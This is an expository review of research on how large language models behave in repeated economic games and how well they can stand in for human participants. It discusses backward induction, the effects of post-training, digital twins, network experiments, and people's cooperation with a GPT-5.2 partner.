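Teo's main evidence that the models recall a strategy instead of calculating one comes from tests of the game's horizon. The 32B instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80 per cent chance of another round after each round than when it specified ten rounds. The indefinite game would last only five rounds on average, so the model was not simply responding to a longer game. Smaller models and all the base models showed no such difference.

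A player could arrive at the same behaviour by calculation. If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything gets 44, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. By the same reasoning as in the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5, and here δ was 0.8. Full cooperation cannot be an equilibrium when players know the game will last ten rounds.

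Teo's argument therefore rests on the last round, where the 32B model kept contributing even when the prompt included the sentence "This is the final round." A model that had worked out the incentives for itself would have contributed nothing. But the sample prompt in the paper's appendix describes a ten-round task, lists only two past rounds and then labels the next round as the final one. If the models received the prompt in that form, they had contradictory information, and their failure to react is weak evidence about backward induction.

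Even if the result is right, it covers one older family of models, which Alibaba has since followed with Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Larger models such as Gemini 3 Pro stop cooperating in a known last round, so not all LLMs ignore the end of the game. Teo accepts that models larger than those tested may use backward induction. However, defecting in the last round does not prove that a model worked this out itself, because textbooks on repeated games recommend it.

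*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five scripted opponents, without being told the name of the game or the opponent's strategy. The researchers cut off its written reasoning after each sentence, asked which strategy the opponent was following and what the model would do next, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

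The model's belief about its partner tended to change before its choice did. In one round against a partner that always cooperated, the belief settled about halfway through the reasoning, and the probability of defecting rose sharply within five sentences. Against tit-for-tat, the model often took a run of mutual defections to mean that the partner always defected, so it kept defecting. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds it ended with the wrong belief about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in that round's reasoning.

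A model that only recalled a fixed answer to the prisoner's dilemma would not behave like this. This behavior also shows that a model related to Teo's can revise its beliefs, at least after training to reason at length. Recall may still play a part, because the model mentions the option "Cooperate" in its reasoning, and that label could have been enough for it to identify the game. The model may have worked out the opponent's type from the record and then recalled the standard reply to that type.

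### What post-training changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which rewards answers that people approve of and, in reasoning models, answers that are correct. Comparing the base model with the assistant separates post-training from the other possible explanations, because both learned from the same original text and can be given the same record of play.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compares 120 such pairs. The researchers gave each model the record of a game involving a human player, read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible next choices, and compared them with what the person did. The table shows how many times each version predicted better.

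| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, round 1 | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, round 1 | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, round 1 | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with two options each | 14 | 57 |
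| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models predicted people better in one-shot games and at the start of repeated games, but base models predicted them better once the players had played some rounds together. Base models still did better in these later rounds when both versions received identical prompts, and when the prompt asked what a human would do. A general loss of ability from post-training cannot explain this pattern, because it should have made predictions worse in one-shot games too.

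Recall alone cannot explain the difference either, since the base and post-trained models were trained on the same textbooks. But in one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium (0.41) than the base models' did (0.28). Post-training may therefore make a model more likely to give a textbook answer it had already learned. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) found a similar effect from more specialised training. After a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on economics problems, it reached equilibrium more often in games it had not been trained on.

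These results also weaken Teo's claim that predicting the next word cannot produce human deviations. Base models are trained only to predict the next word, and they captured people's behaviour in repeated games better. This makes sense because their training text describes both what people do and what game theorists recommend.

Post-training matters less than the counts suggest in the games closest to those in this report. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, the typical gap in correlation with human choices was only 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for those with at least 14 billion parameters, compared with 0.22 and 0.36 in bargaining. The study also measured how well models predict people's choices, not how the models themselves play, and a model could correctly predict that a person will retaliate without retaliating itself.

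*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much broader comparison, based on records of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Post-trained models predicted people's responses worse than base models did in almost every direct comparison, though the average differences were small (0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models). The gap grew from 0.04 in Qwen 2.5 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, so Teo's experiment used a model family in which post-training had a relatively small effect.

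Part of the gap may arise because post-trained models are too sure of their answers and miss the randomness in human choices. This can't explain all of it, because Binz and colleagues found that the models' most likely answers also matched people's less often than before post-training. They also found that post-training can help if it aims at human behaviour. Even in tasks that were new to it, Centaur, a model trained on records from psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

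The two studies got different results for simple decisions. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, while the other study found that it improved them in one-shot games and lotteries. This may be due to how they measured accuracy. A correlation can be high when a model ranks choices correctly, even if its probabilities are too extreme, whereas the measure Binz and colleagues used penalises misplaced confidence.

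### A complete record of the past

An experimenter can control how much of the past a model sees by shortening the record in the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in four games, with records of between 0 and 80 past rounds. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

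The effect of seeing more past rounds varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost every time whether they saw one past round or 80. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92 per cent with two rounds to 21 per cent with 80. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 75 to 4 per cent.

The content of the record of past rounds mattered more than its length. In a trust game, where one player has to rely on another to return a favour, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in the record with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. Asking models to choose without writing out their reasoning also reduced the decline in cooperation in most cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a model list past defections and justify retaliation.

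A complete record can therefore make some models less forgiving, because the prompt preserves old injuries that people would gradually forget. People given the same record might be no more forgiving than the models. Liu and colleagues cite a human experiment by Ma and colleagues in which a very long memory also reduced cooperation. If people react to a full record as these models do, part of the difference between people and models comes from how experimenters present the game.

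Training can also change how a model uses the record of past rounds. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. When the model could see 80 past rounds, this training raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points across all four games, three of which were not in the training examples. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever the record contained.

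## When can LLMs stand in for people in research?

LLMs can stand in for people when researchers have compared the two on the behaviour a study depends on and found that they match. In comparisons so far, some LLMs have come close to people's average level of cooperation, but they have done much worse at matching how people differ from one another and how people respond to their partners.

A digital twin of a person has to reproduce something different from a twin of a population or of an experiment.

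| Twin of | What it must reproduce | A question for it |
|---|---|---|
| A person | That person's choices, and how they differ from other people's | Would this customer forgive a late delivery? |
| A population | The average, the spread around it and the mix of types | How many members of a group will hold back their contributions? |
| An experiment | How choices change when the experimenter changes the rules or payoffs | Would a longer expected game raise cooperation? |

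A twin can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose an LLM cooperates 20 percentage points more often than people under every set of rules. It is a poor twin of the population, but it perfectly predicts the effect of changing the rules. An LLM that cooperates exactly as often as people under one set of rules, but does not react when the rules change, is a good twin of the population under those rules but a poor predictor of the effect of changing them.

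### Twins of individual people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins of individual people in 19 studies whose plans they had registered in advance. They drew on a panel of Americans who had each spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. To create each twin, the researchers put all of one person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. Then 1,784 panel members and their twins answered the same new questions, which produced 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

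The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Correlation measures, for each question, whether people with higher scores also have twins with higher scores.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
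|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without an LLM | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving each twin more than 500 of a person's answers made it barely more accurate than a model prompted with no personal information. The added answers helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation between the twins' responses and people's own was still only 0.20. The twins' responses therefore account for about 4 per cent (0.2²) of the variation between people on a typical question.

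In an earlier study, Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for twins built from two-hour interviews, but they calculated it across questions for each person, which is an easier test. Almost everyone agrees more with some statements than with others, so a twin could score well by giving the average person's answer to every question, without capturing anything specific to the individual.

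The twins' correlation of 0.20 is low, but it may not be far below the best anyone could achieve with these data. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard statistical method on the same personal information plus other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even with data from 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had seen no answers to the new question, yet they matched the method when it was trained on about 180 participants. Part of the difficulty is therefore that a long questionnaire about someone's personality and preferences does not contain enough information to accurately predict their views on topics such as hiring by algorithm.

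Peng and colleagues identify five distortions in the twins' answers.

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to those of the people themselves |
| Uneven representation | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics |
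| Ideological bias | Twins trusted other people more and were more accepting of hiring algorithms |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins knew facts that people did not, and chose the textbook answer more often |

Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, illustrates stereotyping with a twin that answers as an average woman instead of as a particular woman. The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than for the other distortions. Full twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins (an average gap of 0.132 of the scale) than to people's answers (0.252). But both kinds of twin came from the same LLM and shared the same demographic facts, so their answers would be similar even without stereotyping. People also answer inconsistently from one day to the next, which would leave a gap even between a person and a perfect twin.

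Little of this evidence concerns repeated play. The 19 studies cover subjects such as luxury goods, privacy, fake news and political donations, and none appears to be a repeated game. In repeated games, low variety and hyper-rationality are the distortions most likely to matter, because people playing them differ widely and learn backward induction slowly.

In repeated play, one error can also lead to others. Suppose two people both play grim trigger and cooperate for all ten rounds. A twin of one of them follows the same strategy but defects by mistake in round 3. Both players then defect from round 4 onwards, so the twin's choices are wrong in eight of the ten rounds. A researcher who gives the twin the real record before each choice would count only one error. But a researcher simulating a new game has no real record to give the twin, so the errors would accumulate.

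### What an average can hide

Many researchers only need a simulated population that behaves realistically as a whole, not an accurate copy of each person. Matching the average is not enough for this, because two very different populations can both cooperate 50 per cent of the time. In one, everyone might toss a coin each round, while in the other, half the people always cooperate and the other half always defect.

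With random partners, the two populations look identical in any single round, since both players cooperate in a quarter of the pairs. They diverge if the experimenter lets people leave a partner who has just defected, and then re-pairs at random everyone whose pair broke up. Among the coin-tossers, the share of pairs in which both cooperate stays at 25 per cent, because a partner's last move does not predict the next one. In the second population, where each person always cooperates or always defects, pairs of cooperators stay together while everyone else keeps changing partners. After round 1, the people being re-paired include one cooperator for every two defectors, so one in nine of their new pairs contains two cooperators. The share of pairs in which both cooperate therefore rises to 33 per cent in round 2, and in round n it is n/(2n + 2).

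The table shows the average points in the second population, using the payoffs from the first section (37, 30, 17 and 0).

| Round | Pairs in which both cooperate | Points for a cooperator | Points for a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15.0 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 20.0 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 38% | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 45% | 27.3 | 18.8 |

In the population of cooperators and defectors, cooperators earn more from round 3 onwards, which would give real defectors a reason to change. Among the coin-tossers, cooperating earns an average of 15 points in every round and defecting earns 27. A researcher who used the coin-tossers as a stand-in for the other population would conclude that letting people leave bad partners achieves nothing.

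### A network of neighbours

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on the average, the spread and the response to partners. They used an earlier experiment in which groups of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. One network was a lattice of 625 positions with four neighbours each, and the other was an irregular network of 604 positions with two to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round.

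In each round, a player either cooperated with all neighbours or defected against all of them. A cooperator earned 7 points from each neighbour who cooperated, and a defector earned 10. Neither earned anything from a neighbour who defected, so the dilemma is slightly milder than the standard one. Players did not know how many rounds there would be.

The LLMs played on the same networks with the same payoffs. Their prompts called the two options green and brown and listed only the previous round's choices and earnings. The prompts also stated that the neighbours were human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this affected the LLMs' behaviour substantially.

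The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice. Cooperation differed markedly between the models, so the researchers chose the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, for the remaining tests. The table gives average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
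| Irregular network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Irregular network, changing neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

Llama 4's average cooperation rate on the lattice differed from the human average by 7.7 percentage points, but this close match is weak evidence because the researchers chose the model for it. If nine models had average cooperation rates spread uniformly at random between 0 and 100 per cent, the chance that at least one would fall within 7.7 points of the human average would be 1 − (1 − 0.154)⁹, or about 78 per cent. The irregular network is a fairer test because it wasn't used to choose the model. There the difference was 9.1 points, although Llama 4's cooperation still fell early and then levelled off, as people's did.

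The LLMs' cooperation rates varied far less than people's. If the individual rates on the lattice with fixed neighbours followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of people would have cooperated between 20 and 54 per cent of the time, and two-thirds of the LLMs between 22 and 36 per cent. Even the LLMs' small variation may be mostly chance. If every player had the same 29 per cent chance of cooperating in each of, say, 50 rounds, their rates would still have a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points, close to the LLMs' 6.9.

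Differences in players' positions may explain the apparent exception on the irregular network, where the LLMs' spread with fixed neighbours (0.148) was nearly the same as people's. Players on that network had different numbers of neighbours, so even identical players could behave differently. On the lattice, everyone had four neighbours, and people still varied widely.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the human cooperation rates with those of simulated players who each cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the human average. These random players matched the distribution of human rates better than the LLMs did on the lattice with changing neighbours and on the irregular network with fixed ones. The LLMs did better on the irregular network with changing neighbours. The random players had an advantage because they were given the correct average, but LLMs that can convincingly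 stand in for a population should still easily outperform a model in which everyone has the same probability of cooperating.

The averages in the table also show how well Llama 4 could stand in for the experiment's participants. When neighbours changed every round, people cooperated about 8 points less than when they stayed the same, on both networks. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the lattice but 5 points more on the irregular network. Someone using it to predict the effect of changing neighbours on the irregular network would have got the direction wrong.

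### Similar averages from different rules

People and LLMs also reached their averages in different ways. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely players were to cooperate given the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. They did this separately for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. In each group, people's likelihood of cooperating roughly followed a straight line when plotted against that share.

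The LLMs usually responded to their neighbours too, but their response was often steeper than people's and nonlinear. After they cooperated on the lattice with fixed neighbours, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by 40 percentage points. After they defected, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction to people. Twenty repetitions of the simulation gave consistent results, so one unusual run cannot explain the difference.

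Some people in the original experiment may have had no stable strategy, so the researchers replaced a fifth of the LLMs with players that chose at random. On the lattice, this raised the correlation with the human ups and downs in cooperation from round to round from 0.28 to 0.47. It also reduced the error in the response after cooperating, from about 40 points to 26, which is still large. On the irregular network, adding random players made the match with individual cooperation rates slightly worse.

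With more random players, the lattice simulation came even closer to the human level of cooperation. The typical gap in each round was smallest, at 4.9 points instead of 9.8, when 60 per cent of the players chose at random. This is probably because the LLMs cooperated less than people and the random players cooperated more, so a mixture lands in between. The closer match does not mean that 60 per cent of people choose at random, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues do not present the random players as a way of making the model human-like.

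### A twin of 121 games

A good twin of an experiment should reproduce how people's behavior changes when the payoffs change. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points and mutual defection 5, while the temptation T ranged from 5 to 15 and the sucker's payoff S from 0 to 10. Only some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperating was the better choice whatever the other player did.

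Three small open models played each game 20 times. The table compares them with people and with the Nash equilibrium.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across the games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.402 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.568 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.78 |

Llama matched people most closely from game to game, although the Nash equilibrium came closer to people's overall average. The equilibrium predicts too much cooperation in some games and too little in others, and these errors largely cancel out in the average. Llama's cooperation rate in a given game still typically differed from people's by about 18 percentage points, though some of that gap is chance because 20 plays give only a rough estimate.

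Llama's match with people depended heavily on how the researchers obtained its answers.

| Method | Llama's cooperation |
|---|---|
| Ask for a single letter | Almost random |
| Ask for a long answer, then have Qwen extract the choice | Rises in games where cooperating is always better |
| Also guide Llama through a comparison of the payoffs | High where S ≥ T and low where T is above 10 |
| Also have Qwen reject illogical answers | Close to the human pattern |

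The researchers tried several versions of the guiding prompt and the logic check. They kept the versions that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T, reasoning that cooperating is the only sensible choice there. These are only 21 of the 121 games, but people also cooperated distinctly more in them than in the others, so the procedure built part of the human pattern into Llama's results.

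Cera Palatsi and colleagues did not select for Llama's low cooperation where T is above 10, so their procedure did not build in the whole pattern. Qwen and Mistral went through the same steps but matched people less closely. The researchers compare their logic check to the attention checks used in surveys. But the logic check removed answers with faulty reasoning, while the human data include choices people made for bad reasons or no reason.

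The instructions differed too. The models often tried to beat the other player, so the researchers told them that only their own points mattered. Some of the people also seem to have been trying to beat the other player. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, sorted the participants into five types.

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | Cooperating cannot leave them behind the other player (S ≥ T) |
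| Pessimist | 21% | The worst outcome of cooperating beats the worst outcome of defecting (S > 5) |
| Optimist | 20% | The best outcome of cooperating beats the best outcome of defecting (T < 10) |
| Trustful | 17% | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | At random |

Under these rules, only the trustful players and about half of the undefined ones cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, for a cooperation rate of 23 per cent. Cera Palatsi and colleagues deliberately tried to match only population averages, so their results do not show whether Llama reproduces this mix of player types.

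That limitation matters more in repeated games, where people can find out what type of partner they have. The human games were all single rounds, so matching them isn't evidence that Llama reciprocates or forgives as people do. In Gao and Raffo's 100-round game, Llama 3.1 8B responded to changing partners in the opposite direction to people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also tested it alongside eight other models, and at least one of the others behaved more like people.

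### Reproducing the published result

A twin can also fail by reproducing the result of a famous experiment when real people no longer do. Peng and colleagues tested default effects, people's tendency to stay with the option they start with. Their human participants showed the effect with a green energy plan but not with organ donation. The twins showed no effect for green energy but a strong one for organ donation, the subject of a well-known 2003 study.

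Something similar happened with fake news. Earlier research suggested that reminding people about accuracy makes them less willing to share false headlines. The reminder had no reliable effect on the participants, but the twins responded as the earlier research predicted. Peng and colleagues suspect that the LLM had learned the published findings from its training text.

The twins did not repeat every textbook finding. In one study, people showed the attraction effect but the twins did not. This effect occurs when adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. In another study, writing about gratitude made both people and twins report more gratitude, though the effect on the twins was larger.

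If an LLM reproduces a classic result from repeated games, such as the collapse of cooperation in the last round, that is weak evidence that it could predict what people would do under a new rule. Unpublished human data or games with unfamiliar rules provide a better test.

### Personas and training on human choices

Giving each copy of a model a different persona may add little variety. In the Columbia University study by Peng and colleagues, more detailed personas helped only a little. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues described their players as students, as men or women, or as both, and found no significant difference between the three versions. Varying the temperature at random between players did not widen the spread either.

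Personas may work better if researchers choose the mix to fit human data. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an experiment by Horton in which GPT-3, without a persona, always chose the split that gave the two players the most in total. To reproduce people's choices, Horton needed a population with about 52 per cent selfish personas, 32 per cent that cared about the total and 15 per cent that disliked inequality. A mix chosen this way will match the choices it was fitted to, so the useful test is whether it also predicts behaviour in a different game.

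Another remedy is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, on records of what people chose. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model did. But when Peng and colleagues built twins of individual people on Centaur instead of GPT, the twins performed worse. The cause could be Centaur's older Llama base model, the format of the prompts, or questions too different from Centaur's training data. Xie and Zhu have also argued that Centaur may have learned a shortcut for predicting answers in psychological tasks.

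Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's answers and tried newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of these did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Kolluri and colleagues have fine-tuned LLMs to predict behaviour in social science experiments, and Peng and colleagues suggest combining such models with detailed information about individuals.

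A fine-tuned twin for repeated games would need testing on whole games it had not seen in training, with new payoffs or a new continuation probability. A test that held back only some rounds of familiar games would be too easy, because a model could do well by learning how cooperation usually develops in those games.

### Using simulated players to predict real ones

LLMs can help predict people's behavior even if they don't copy it faithfully. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) trained a separate, simpler prediction model on data generated by LLM players, then tested it on real people. In their game, a customer plays repeatedly with the same travel agent, which is a program. Each round, the agent picks a hotel review to show the customer, who decides whether to accept the hotel. The customer gains only if the hotel is good, and over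 several rounds can learn whether the agent's reviews are honest.

A model trained only on data from LLM players predicted people's choices more accurately than one trained on data from 110 human players, provided there were enough LLM players. The advantage was small. Seven ways of combining LLMs, human data and fine-tuning all predicted between 77.5 and 80.1 per cent of choices correctly. LLM players are also cheap enough to produce in very large numbers, so the comparison is between a small set of human data and a much larger set of imperfect data.

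Training on LLM data alone also made the predictions less well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities were further from how often people made each choice. This could mislead a hotel website that needed to know whether a customer was 60 or 90 per cent likely to accept, even if the model usually predicted the right choice. Adding human data improved calibration. In the best version of the method, the researchers fine-tuned the LLM on human choices, then used the same choices again, alongside the simulated ones, to train the prediction model. This nearly halved the calibration error compared with using the fine-tuned LLM's data alone.

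The simulated data were more useful when the LLM players reacted to past rounds as people did. Predictions were worse when the LLM players relied mainly on how positive the current review sounded, and they also became noticeably worse when the players could see only the last one or two rounds. This is good evidence that LLMs can capture something useful about how people respond to a partner's record. The evidence comes mainly from one type of game, although preliminary tests with buyers and sellers were also encouraging.

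Shapira and colleagues could test how well the method worked against real choices. Someone who used simulated customers because no human data existed would not know whether the predictions were accurate or well calibrated.

### Pilot studies

Using LLMs in place of people is easiest to justify when planning experiments that people will later take part in. Cera Palatsi and colleagues extended their 121 games to 441 by adding 320 combinations of payoffs that the original participants had never played. They preregistered a human experiment to test whether Llama or the Nash equilibrium better predicts how people play the new games. A wrong prediction would do little harm, because researchers would discover the error when people played the games.

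Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues likewise think LLMs can help scale up simulations and explore conditions that are hard to study with people, provided that researchers first compare the models with human data. A game on a network of 600 people is expensive to run even once, but researchers can simulate it on dozens of networks to help them choose which to test with people.

A pilot with LLMs gives only a rough idea of the result, however many copies take part. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. The researchers say this is similar to the error from asking only about ten people. Adding more twins would not remove the error, because the twins tend to err in the same direction.

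Experts' predictions may be a cheap alternative to twins. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The effect on real participants fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, while the effect on the twins fell outside it in three. Five experiments are too few to show that experts are generally better than twins, but researchers could easily collect both kinds of prediction before an experiment and see which is closer to the result.

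The greatest risk in a pilot is that researchers will abandon an idea because the LLMs do not respond to it. If researchers had used the twins to pilot the two default experiments, the results would have led them towards the organ donation study, which showed no effect in people, and away from the green energy study, which did. Running an unsuccessful experiment costs money, but the human data reveal the mistake. If researchers drop an experiment because of a misleading pilot, they may never find out that it would have worked.

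## How do people treat LLM partners, and should LLMs behave more like people?

When people could chat with their partner, they cooperated with an LLM at least as much as with another person. In several experiments without chat, people cooperated less with machines than with other people. How people treat an LLM affects how well it can work as an assistant or negotiator, and it also matters for deciding whether developers should try to make LLMs behave more like people.

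What people expect a partner to do can differ from what they think it should do. A customer might expect a shop's chatbot to refuse a refund but think it should give one. Game experiments measure expectations better than they measure opinions about what a partner should do. The choice to cooperate also depends on more than expectations, because someone who expects a partner to cooperate can either cooperate too or take advantage of the partner. Low cooperation with machines could therefore mean that people distrust them, or that people trust them but don't care what happens to them.

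### Talking to GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British universities each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs were the same as in the first section (37, 30, 17 and 0), and each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. Three groups played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, and were told so. The model kept no memory from one game to the next. People in the fourth group played each other. The table gives cooperation rates as percentages.

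| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Participant cooperated, all rounds | 48.9 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| Participant cooperated, first round of each game | 57.7 | 91.5 | 88.9 | 82.8 |
| Participant cooperated, last three games | 54.8 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 80.0 |
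| Both players cooperated | 45.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 69.0 |

One chat before each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one point to that. The increase came from the people, because GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% of games or more, whether or not it could chat.

With chat before every round, people cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the last three games, the difference was 3.0 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.562). The table's last row shows a larger gap of 14 points, but that gap partly reflects how rarely GPT-5.2 defected first, so the participants' own choices are a better measure of how they treated their partners.

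The groups differed in more than chat and partner. Both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the other two played in Birmingham. The change of university could explain a difference of 8 points, but is unlikely to explain one of 35. People also had 40 seconds for each chat with another person and 120 seconds for each chat with the AI, whose replies took time to arrive.

A more serious gap is that no group of people played each other without chat. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that communication removes the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Without this fourth group, their experiment can't show that there was a penalty to remove. People who played the AI without chat cooperated in the first round of 57.7 per cent of games. That is within the range that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate for people playing each other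 at values of δ above and below 0.8, although their estimates assume a smaller loss from cooperating when the other player defects.

Anwar and Georgalos also compare their results with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people without chat cooperated with each other only 26.1 per cent of the time. Players in that experiment saw each other's moves through a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. These errors raised the break-even belief from 27 to 40 per cent, which should have lowered cooperation whoever the partner was, so the comparison is weak evidence that people prefer machines.

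Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64.3 per cent of games against GPT-5.2, and in nearly all of those games the person defected first. This was usually a mistake, because the model almost always retaliated, and in about six in ten cases it kept defecting until the game ended. Participants seem to have learned from this, as the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

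### How to infer a strategy from choices

People who cooperate at a high rate might either tolerate a defection or punish it. To find out which, Anwar and Georgalos used strategy frequency estimation, the usual way of estimating how common each strategy is in a group. The method needs a list of candidate strategies, and they used always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a milder trigger strategy that punishes for two rounds, and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

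The method assumes that each participant follows one of these strategies but makes the wrong move with probability γ in each round. Suppose a participant plays n rounds, and m of the choices match what strategy k prescribes. The likelihood of those choices under strategy k is then

P(choices | k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m).

For example, over five rounds, a partner defects only in round 3 and the participant defects only in round 4. With γ = 0.1, the likelihoods are as follows (C stands for cooperate and D for defect).

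| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Matches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C | 5 | 0.590 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D | 4 | 0.066 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.00009 |

Tit-for-tat explains this record nine times as well as the next best strategies. The method does not assign each participant to the best-fitting strategy, however. It looks for the share π of each strategy in the group, along with the value of γ, that makes everyone's choices as likely as possible. That means maximising

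Σ log [Σ π_k × P(choices of i | k)],

where the outer sum runs over participants i, the inner sum runs over strategies k, and the shares add up to 1.

If both the partner and the participant in the example had cooperated in all five rounds, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperating would each have a likelihood of 0.590. Only rounds after a defection can distinguish these strategies.

### More lenient with the AI than with people

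The table shows the estimated percentage of participants following each strategy.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Always cooperate | 5.6 | 13.7 | 40.1 | 14.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9.4 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| Grim trigger | 40.0 | 55.6 | 12.4 | 28.3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 4.8 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
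| Two-round punishment | 0.0 | 8.2 | 20.7 | 4.6 |

Anwar and Georgalos found that chat almost eliminated the strategy of always defecting. When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, while the most common strategy with the AI was to always cooperate.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in tit-for-tat than for the rise in unconditional cooperation. Tit-for-tat fell by 39.5 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Unconditional cooperation rose by 25.5 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −1 to 52, includes zero. Even with the AI, 54 per cent of participants used strategies that respond to a defection by defecting.

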